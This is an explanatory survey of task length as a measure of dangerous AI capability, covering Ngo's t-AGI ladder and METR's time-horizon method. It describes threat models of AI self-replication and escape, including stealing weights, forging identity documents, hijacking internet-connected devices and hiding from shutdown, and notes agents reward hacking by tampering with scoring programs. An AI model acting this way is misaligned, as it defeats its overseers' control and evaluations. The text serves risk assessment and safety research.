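# Task length as a measure of the capabilities that misaligned AI would need

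## Why threat models need capability levels, and what a long task is

Task length is the time a person would need to do a task that might be given to an AI system. Researchers grade AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. Answering a trivia question takes a person about a second, while writing a new operating system takes people a month or more. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) turned this into a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can match people across most mental work. On his scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a related quantity, the task length beyond which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) fails more than half the time. It publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time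 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as new models appear.

Both scales appear in arguments about whether AI could become dangerous. Seizing power, or escaping permanently from a company's computers, looks like a long and complicated task, so an AI system that can only complete hour-long tasks would seem unable to do either. How far that reasoning holds depends on what each danger requires of an AI system and on what people mean by "long".

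### Misalignment, takeover and gradual disempowerment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers can produce such a system without noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location instead of learning to collect the coin.

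Misalignment alone is not a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people would lose control of an AI system only if three factors coincided: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a misaligned system might still stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. Task length measures only capability, so propensity and opportunity have to be assessed with other kinds of evidence.

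Researchers discuss two very different ways AI development could end badly. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. Gradual disempowerment is slower and doesn't require a malicious actor or a single seizure of power. People lose influence as institutions hand work and decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to give its citizens a say. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, contrasts them with conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

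A takeover also requires different capabilities from gradual disempowerment, because the AI has to prevail over people who resist. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that employers and officials prefer to people in almost every line of work, and perhaps no single task has to be especially hard.

### Threat models and prerequisites

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen. A threat model's prerequisites are the capabilities its scenario requires.

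*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is based on a threat model in which an AI system copies itself to servers outside its developer's control. It adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works backwards to whatever would have to happen first, to identify four capabilities the system would need. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), replicate onto new computers, obtain resources such as computing power and the money to rent it, and stay on those computers once people start looking for it. *RepliBench* includes tests for each capability. In one test, the model must open a cloud computing account. In another, it must fake a selfie and a matching identity document to pass the kind of customer check that banks use.

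AISI reasons that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model which can do them all would manage the whole. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that a perfect score would not mean that a model would try. AISI tested seven leading models, and the best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Every model failed the identity check. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed evidence on systems up to mid-2025, found two studies of replication with conflicting results and rated the evidence "speculative".

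By October 2026, GLM-5.2 and stronger models had replicated themselves from start to finish in experiments that Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran at the AI company Anthropic and described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Reuters (2026), in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, noted that Anthropic had left out some security steps, so the tests were easier than replicating in the real world.

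The replicator that Zhou and Freeman have in mind would also break into internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, and run on those. It would then need no rented server, and so no money or forged papers. If its weights were already public, it could download them instead of stealing them. Prerequisites therefore depend on the path to harm, and an argument that some harm is out of reach because models lack a certain skill can fail if it leaves out a path that doesn't require that skill.

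In the same work, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer (small by current standards) could already complete many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they had to string the steps together. Completing a whole job seems to be a separate ability, which short tests can miss.

### Why "human-level" is too coarse

AI companies already base safety rules on the capabilities a model would need to cause harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. For each path it defines a "critical capability level", the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to follow it. Google treats the risk of developing and releasing a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of these levels and none of the lower ones that Google tracks for lesser harms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety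 Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. The wording of a threshold therefore matters a good deal.

"Human-level AI" would be a poor wording because it doesn't specify which human, at what work, or with how much time. In the server scenario, a system might match a competent person at opening a cloud account, which takes minutes, but be very bad at keeping a hidden network of machines running for weeks. It is unclear whether such a system is human-level. Ngo argues that treating AGI as a binary threshold makes less sense as systems get closer to it, and he proposes a continuous spectrum instead.

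Another problem is that AI systems are good and bad at different things from people, a profile researchers call "jagged". If "human-level" means matching people at everything, systems will reach it too late for the label to serve as a warning, because a system that cannot load a dishwasher might still copy itself across the internet. Systems met a weaker definition, matching people at something impressive such as a graduate science exam, years ago without anyone losing control of them.

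A better scale would have to show which of two models is closer to a dangerous level, and roughly how much closer. People would have to be able to measure a system before it can do the harmful thing. The scale would also have to track the capabilities the scenario requires, so that a higher score means a system is closer to being able to carry it out.

These demands conflict. One of Google's critical levels applies to a model that people have used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. That definition practically describes the danger, but nobody can observe the level until the acceleration has happened. Google therefore sets somewhat earlier "alert thresholds", which are supposed to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Anyone can run exam-style tests early and rank models by score, but these tests track the danger less closely.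 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and worse in real conditions. A high score on an undergraduate chemistry exam, for example, is weak evidence that a model could keep a network of stolen machines running.

Duration looks promising by comparison because it puts very different jobs on one scale, and researchers can time people at a task long before any AI system can do it. It is much less certain that duration tracks what a dangerous scenario requires. Ngo's intuition is that staying coherent over time is very hard, even for people, and that a system that stays on course through a month of legitimate work presumably has some of the abilities that a month of illegitimate work would require.

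But hours of labour will not capture every relevant capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, and only the entry on agentic capabilities concerns making and carrying out plans. The others include deception, persuasion and situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test). Deceiving someone may take a skilled liar only five minutes, so the time taken may not reflect the skill required. According to the report, experts also do not agree on which combination or level of capabilities would be enough for loss of control, so there is no agreed target for any scale to measure.

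### Three things called a long task

When people call a task long, they may mean the hours a person would need to do it, the hours an AI system spends running, or how far into the future the plan reaches. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by the others.

Suppose that a misaligned system writes software that lets a network of hijacked machines take orders and repair itself. A skilled engineer would need a week for this, but the system does it in an hour. The work becomes useful a year later, when investigators shut down the original servers and the copies keep running. The length of this task could be given as a week, an hour or a year. Such durations also differ in more ordinary cases. Buying a thirty-year bond takes ten minutes, but the bond pays out over three decades. A customer-service chatbot can run all year without a break and never do anything that would take a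 clerk longer than a phone call.

Duration scales measure a task by the hours a human would need to do it. The software for the hijacked network counts as a one-week task, meaning a working week. METR likewise equates a month with 167 working hours. METR states that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

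The misreading is still common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites METR's trend as evidence about "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate", the interpretation that METR rejects. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes and start on the next one. Someone who takes the horizon as a limit on how long the agent can operate might wrongly conclude that it is harmless after two hours.

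Human hours are preferable to an AI system's running time, partly because running time depends on the equipment. The same model on chips twice as fast would finish every task in half the time without being any more capable. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary so much with the company hosting the model and the way testers set up the agent. Ngo also limits only the human experts to time t. The AI has no time limit, and he expects that in most cases the real obstacle is being able to do the task at all.

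The reach of a plan is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that testing whether a one-year plan works takes a year. Asking a model to write such a plan is quicker, but writing a plan is a short task even when the plan covers decades, and Ngo doubts that written plans help much. The best ones, he says, often have the form "try X, see what happens, iterate", and the iterating is the part that takes people months.

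Still, running time and reach both matter for preventing harm, and human hours could understate the danger from each. If an agent can do a week of human hacking work in an hour, the defenders have an hour to respond. A misaligned system that behaves well for a year while it waits for an opportunity is following a plan with a long reach, but the waiting adds nothing to the length of the task, because a person would not have to work at it either.

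### From task length to possible scenarios

If researchers know that an AI system can do tasks of length t, what can they infer about which scenarios are possible?

Task length can be used to rule a scenario out or, more ambitiously, to help show that it has become possible. If a scenario contains a step that would take a person a year, and nobody can split that step up or find a way around it, then a system limited to one-day tasks should not be able to carry out the scenario by itself. A long enough t is not sufficient to make the scenario possible, because the system must also be good at the right kind of work, reliable enough to recover from its own mistakes, and in a position to act. Even then, the scenario may be unlikely, since the system may have no inclination to carry it out.

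The meaning of a very large t is unsettled. METR warns that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught", and gives the example of a system with a three-year horizon. Such a system might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's tests cannot show which, because they include no back-and-forth with a human. The difference might matter little to an employer, but it could be decisive for a takeover, because a system working against the wishes of everyone around it has no manager to correct its mistakes.

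## The t-AGI ladder, from one second to one year

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* began as two Twitter threads, in which Ngo set out a ladder of six time limits. For each limit, he listed tasks that an AI system would have to do better than human experts given that much time.

| The experts' time | What the system would have to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia; predict what happens when someone pushes a string; name the objects in a picture; spot an ungrammatical sentence |
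| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video; look up a fact; defend an opinion; blur a photo in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam; write a blog post; diagnose a patient; give a legal opinion; provide therapy; learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; develop an app; run an experiment; review a scientific paper; become good at a new game or program |
| 1 month | Found a startup; supervise a large project; write an operating system; make a scientific discovery; become proficient in a new field |
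| 1 year | Practically everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He had come up with the ladder two years earlier and found it described events since then well, though he admitted he wouldn't have published it if he had changed his mind.

Several rungs include tasks that require learning. People can pick up the rules of a new game in an hour, become good at it in a day, and become proficient in a field in a month. A system therefore can't climb the ladder just by knowing a lot at the start.

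### What the definition leaves open

A t-AGI has to beat "most" experts on "most" cognitive tasks, and one reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* took "most" to mean more than half in both cases. On that reading, a 1-day AGI could lose to every expert on nearly half of all day-long tasks and beat only a narrow majority of experts on the rest.

Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, so it is unclear what "most" of them would be. Another reader suggested agreeing on a procedure for drawing up the list, such as sampling task descriptions from a language model. The choice matters because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system might perform at the one-second level on some tasks and at the one-day level on others, so its t would depend on how many of each the list contains. A single number also doesn't show a system's extreme strengths and weaknesses. Two systems could have the same t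 even if one is excellent at hacking and poor at therapy and the other is the reverse.

The time limits only make sense for tasks that suit them. Experts given one second to write an operating system would produce nothing, so a model that wrote a few lines of working code would beat them. Ngo avoids this problem by listing, for each rung, tasks that an expert could plausibly do in about the time allowed.

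He compares AI with experts because most people have very little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess, for example, means little because most hardly play. He doubts that the exact standard of expertise matters much. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the time limit doesn't count the years of practice behind an expert's one-second answer.

In the discussion under the post, Ngo says the whole point of the framework is that only the humans have a time limit. He also sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests that a principled way to account for this would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs, but he expects the fraction to be negligible for almost any task that an AI can do at all. If he were wrong about some task, a system could count as capable of it but be unable to do it in secret, because it would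 first have to take over a noticeable share of the world's computers.

### Beating groups of people

A t-AGI is compared with experts who work alone, so the scale cannot describe a system that outdoes whole organisations. Ngo therefore defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo everyone alive working together for a year.

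Setting n to 1 gives a stricter standard than the original definition, because a (t,1)-AGI has to beat everyone, including the best in the world, while a t-AGI has to beat only most experts. Ngo predicts that the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. For example, the first system to beat most experts at 100-hour tasks, or two and a half weeks of work, would be far ahead of everyone at one-hour tasks. He doesn't derive the factor of 100, but it is plausible that systems would be better at short tasks than at long ones, since a system that often failed at one-hour tasks would struggle to finish a job that contained a hundred of them.

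The number of people matters for takeover, because a system trying to seize power would face companies, police forces and armies. We can't tell whether it would win just from knowing that it is a 1-month AGI. The top of the (t,n) scale is impossible to test. As one reader pointed out, eight billion people cannot in practice work together on one task for a year, so there is no human result to compare a system with.

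### Why longer tasks should be harder

Length is not an obvious measure of difficulty. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that people don't differ in the length of task they can handle. A poor programmer can't write short programs or long ones, and teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. AI systems, however, seemed to struggle with length itself. When a Claude model played Pokémon, it spent hours on levels that a person could finish in minutes, because it forgot where it was and repeated what it had already done.

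Ngo's first reason for expecting task length to matter is that even humans struggle to stay coherent over time, although he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. One reader doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Someone else answered that they had to plan months ahead to decide where to live and hunt. The first reader replied that people have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, so evolution has had little time to improve the kind of coherence that experts need today. If so, human difficulty with long projects is weak evidence that AI developers will struggle to build systems that can complete them.

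A stronger reason, in principle, is Ngo's argument that the longer a model works on a task, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. After a few hundred steps, the model is dealing with the results of its own earlier choices, including mistakes that may not appear in that data.

Practice on long tasks also takes more computing power and more real time, so developers collect fewer examples. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with video games. Developers can have a model predict the next word a billion times, but playing a billion ten-hour games would take ten billion hours, and there aren't a billion games anyway.

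Ngo predicts that month-long tasks will become possible for AI closer together than people would expect without his framework, though not necessarily at the same moment. This makes the framework testable, at least roughly. If AI systems could do some year-long tasks long before they could do many one-day tasks, a single t would describe them poorly.

### Cotra's horizon length

For the claim about computing power, Ngo refers to a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra released it in 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. The report estimates when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Several of its estimates come down to a multiplication:

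C = F × H × D

C is the total number of calculations in training, F is the number the model performs per second of experience, D is the number of data points it needs, and H is the "effective horizon length", the seconds of experience that go into one data point.

Cotra gave examples of H in an interview with Filan (2021). A language model gets feedback after every word. A model that plays StarCraft may get feedback only at the end of a ten-minute game, and a model that practises college mathematics might spend an hour on a problem before checking the answer. In evolution, one data point is an animal's whole life, and the outcome is whether it had offspring.

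A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. Suppose an image classifier gets feedback on only half of its answers. Developers can compensate by using more images, which the model can process in parallel. Making a cup of coffee gives clear feedback, but only after a series of steps that have to happen in order. Developers can make such a task easier to learn by rewarding steps along the way.

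According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra considered three ranges for H: up to about 17 minutes, about 17 minutes to 12 days, and about 12 days to 32 years. The central estimates of the computation needed for training were 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 calculations, so each thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplied the estimate by about 300. Cotra named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

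Cotra's H describes how a model learns, whereas Ngo's t describes what the finished system can do. Either can be longer than the other. An expert might need an hour to choose a drug for a clinical trial, but the feedback arrives years later. A large program takes a person a month to write, yet automatic tests can give a model feedback every few minutes. A modern system also doesn't have a single H. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that language models first learn to predict text, with a horizon of one step, and that their later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one.

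*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a small test of how training cost rises with the horizon. The researchers trained models to recognise handwritten digits and varied h, the number of steps over which the training method takes later rewards into account. Their theory predicted that the variance of the training signal would be roughly

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π reflects uncertainty about which earlier action earned a reward. At h = 1 only the latest action can have earned it, so the second term is zero. When h is large, the variance grows in proportion to h. The amount of training a model needs should therefore be a linear function of the horizon, a + bh, where a is fixed. The number of steps the models needed to reach 99% accuracy fitted such a line closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger models.

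If the result carries over to other tasks, doubling an already long horizon doubles the amount of training needed but does not change how that amount grows with the size of the model. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), on training agents that act over many steps, cites this finding to support adjusting the length of practice to an agent's skill. But in the digits experiment, nothing the model did affected what it saw next, so it never had to explore. The experiment therefore supports Ngo's claim that long-horizon training takes more resources, but gives little indication of how much training a task like running a company would need.

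### The forecasts of 2023

In the discussion under his post, Ngo made a forecast, which he called "very haphazard", that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. He counted a day as 10,000 seconds and started from one second, so reaching a day would take four tenfold increases, or six years. He therefore put coherence over several days six or seven years away. But Ngo had also called existing systems nearly 1-minute AGIs, and starting from a minute would bring the date forward by more than two and a half years.

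Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He made a table of his and Ngo's forecasts, with a question mark beside Ngo's name because he was guessing at Ngo's numbers. All values are in seconds.

| Year | Ngo, as Kokotajlo understood him | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
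| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |
| 2029 | 10,000 | – |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 | – |

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for the jump. He thought that systems very good at all 2,000-second tasks (about 33 minutes) would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to generalise to much longer ones. He also thought such systems would automate large parts of AI research, which would speed up the next advance, and so on. He disagreed with Cotra about training for a related reason. He believed developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on long ones, using around 10^29 calculations in total, whereas he thought Cotra's view implied something like 10^36.

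METR's measurements allow a partial check of Ngo's haphazard guess of tenfold growth every 1.5 years, which means a doubling about every 165 days. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2023 that matches this, at 165 days on its original tasks, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. On an enlarged set of tasks, the estimate for the same period fell to 131 days, compared with about 196 days over the whole record. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new figures, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently. Ngo's rate, 4.6-fold a year, falls between the two.

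Growth accelerated, as Kokotajlo had predicted, and he later wrote that his comment seemed to be "holding up pretty well". The cause is less clear. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new way of training could produce a one-time boost, which would look like the start of Kokotajlo's curve for a while without involving either of his mechanisms.

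The levels in the table are harder to check than the growth rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, or about 3,500 seconds, which is far above both forecasts for 2025. But Kokotajlo's figures are for systems that can do practically all relevant intellectual tasks of a given length, whereas METR's horizon is the length of task, mainly in software, at which a model succeeds half the time. A system could easily have an hour-long horizon on METR's tasks and a t of a few minutes overall.

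Even within software, there is less evidence for the higher rungs of the ladder. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range through which the best models advanced in 2025. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so they could not show whether a system had reached the one-month rung.

The type of software task may matter as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the work is easy and inexpensive to check and needs few new ideas. Epoch AI likewise warns that work that is hard to check may not have sped up at all. Such a wide gap between the two kinds of work would count against Ngo's prediction that tasks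 of the same length become possible at around the same time.

Measurements of past growth also do not settle the main disagreement. Kokotajlo said that his forecast and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". He thought Ngo would measure the growth rate and assume that it continued for years. Kokotajlo would use the same data to estimate how long was left before runaway acceleration in AI research began, and would look for signs that automation was already speeding up the research.

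### Whether the ladder ends at one year

Ngo stops at one year because he thinks that almost every longer project breaks down into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A reader replied that people need more than a year to master a profession, such as surgery, or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. The reader argued that if an AI system could do every existing job but could not learn a new one, people would still matter to the economy, because new professions keep appearing.

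Ngo lists becoming proficient in a new field as a one-month task, so it is hard to see why ten years of learning shouldn't also be on the ladder. One possible answer is that learning is preparation rather than a task, since the experts in Ngo's comparison have already done their training, but that would also exclude his one-month example.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, defends the shorter limit by pointing to staff turnover. If the average employee leaves an AI company within a year, a series of people who each stay less than a year can do valuable work. This is a good argument about projects, but it doesn't address the point about professions, because those employees arrive with many years of education.

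However, AI systems may not need to repeat that education. They learn a lot about existing professions from their training data, and once one copy has mastered something new, developers can duplicate it, whereas every human surgeon has to start from the beginning. The reader's objection is strongest for work so new that there is no data about it.

The AI Futures Project gives a different reason to think that the ladder ends somewhere. People manage very long projects with general skills such as planning, remembering, and regrouping when something fails. An AI system with these skills might handle projects of any length, so going from one second to one day could require more new abilities than going from one year to 100,000 years. But this does not show that the ladder ends at one year. When the group asked how long a horizon AI would need to match human programmers, one expert's 80% range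 was 16 hours to two working years.

Being unable to master new professions would probably be a smaller obstacle to takeover than to gradual disempowerment. An AI might seize power with skills that people have already documented well, such as hacking and persuasion. To push people out of the economy entirely, it would also have to do the new jobs that appear in the meantime.

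## How an AI agent's time horizon is measured

Ngo's definition would require comparing an AI system with most experts on most cognitive tasks, which nobody has done. METR's researchers instead recorded which tasks in a fixed set AI agents could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites Ngo's t-AGI and Cotra's horizon length as earlier uses of time to measure AI. The paper adds a test of how an agent's success depends on task length and turns the result into a number.

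### Tasks, people and agents

The original set had about 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to around 30 hours. The other seven, from a collection named RE-Bench, are open-ended problems in machine learning research that experts work on for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

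| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing code for graphics chips |

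A program scores every attempt. Many tasks are pass or fail, and for the rest the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short gets the same zero as one that achieved nothing, so the method doesn't count partial progress, which matters most on the hardest tasks.

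METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. When METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates its length, as happened for 21 of the original tasks.

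An agent consists of a model and a "scaffold", the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. METR first adjusts the scaffold using separate practice tasks. It then starts six independent runs on each real task (the original study used eight), with limits on time and the amount of text the model can use.

Some agents get a passing score through reward hacking, which means passing without doing the intended work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. METR also checks that the agent's text budget was large enough. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

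Running an agent six times on one task is much less informative than running it once on each of six different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

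### From passes and failures to a horizon

The method only makes sense if agents do worse on longer tasks, and they did. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the results of all their models, the logarithm of the time humans took explained about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. Task length also predicted this average better than one model's results predicted another's, although that comparison is a little unfair because averages are easier to predict.

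For each agent, METR then fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = σ(β(ln H − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

H is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The other unknown, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rewritten as odds:

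odds of success = (H/t)^β

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon H of 10 hours and a β of 1. On a one-hour task, its odds of success are 10 to 1, or 91%. On a 40-hour task, they are 1 to 4, or 20%. Its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours, the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. For any success probability p, the horizon is H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

An agent with a 10-hour horizon will sometimes fail at tasks that take a person a few minutes and sometimes succeed at tasks that take a person a week.

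METR chooses the H and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 one, and gives each task less weight if its family is larger. A task in a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

β varies between agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, implying a β of about 0.6. If the agent in the example had this lower β, its horizon would still be 10 hours, but its chance of success would be 80% on the one-hour task and 30% on the 40-hour task. A single horizon figure hides this difference, which matters for any plan that has to work the first time.

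### The original trend

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), and plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and the slope of their line implied that horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

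The researchers started with nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of three months, so the researchers wanted a longer record. Because models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, they wrote the one-to-thirty-second tasks. The longer record roughly agreed with the six-month figure, but its early part depends on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, which don't require a model to act as an agent.

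METR's researchers are more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so if METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too high. If the horizons were all too high by the same factor, the trend line would be higher but no steeper.

Errors that depend on task length change the measured growth rate of time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real programming problems with human time estimates. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over the same period. The people who labelled SWE-bench had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which probably made weaker models look worse and growth look faster.

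The researchers also looked at how agents failed. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting work without checking it. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, because o1's were on harder tasks. Still, they fit the idea that longer horizons come partly from better recovery from mistakes, which any long project requires.

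### A larger task set

By the end of 2025, the best models were passing most of the original tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the revisions addressed confusing instructions, incorrect scoring or ways for agents to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest.

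The horizons of some models changed considerably:

| Model | Original set (minutes) | Enlarged set (minutes) | Confidence interval, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, growth since 2023 looked faster on the new task set than on the old one. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 89 days on the new set, against 109 days on the old one. The models hadn't changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it added them without a strict rule for choosing them. A reasonable change of tasks can therefore shift the doubling time by 20 days.

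### Why the error bars grew

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who had joined METR by then, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but thought it was enough to make a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year look much too conservative.

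The interval is so wide because the task set is nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost everything in it. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. If an agent passes nearly all the tasks under eight hours and most of the longer ones, a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours may fit its results about as well as one that crosses at 60. Researchers would need longer tasks to tell which curve is right.

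In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Exact values in that range are therefore uncertain, but a model near the top of the chart has still passed many tasks of several hours, which is good evidence that it is more capable than a model with a one-hour horizon.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the entire original study. Some attempts would also fail, and METR would get no usable time from them.

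### How the analysis changes the answer

The choice of statistical method matters more when few tasks are informative. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The fitting procedure had included a penalty for large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

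METR then recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions:

| Assumption | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 12 hours |
| The model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

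The nine-hour result is strange because METR had improved the model's scores, yet its horizon fell. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make a steep curve fit poorly. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Mistakes on easy tasks can therefore lengthen an agent's measured horizon.

METR tried several other curves to avoid this problem. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting had the same steepness for every agent. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

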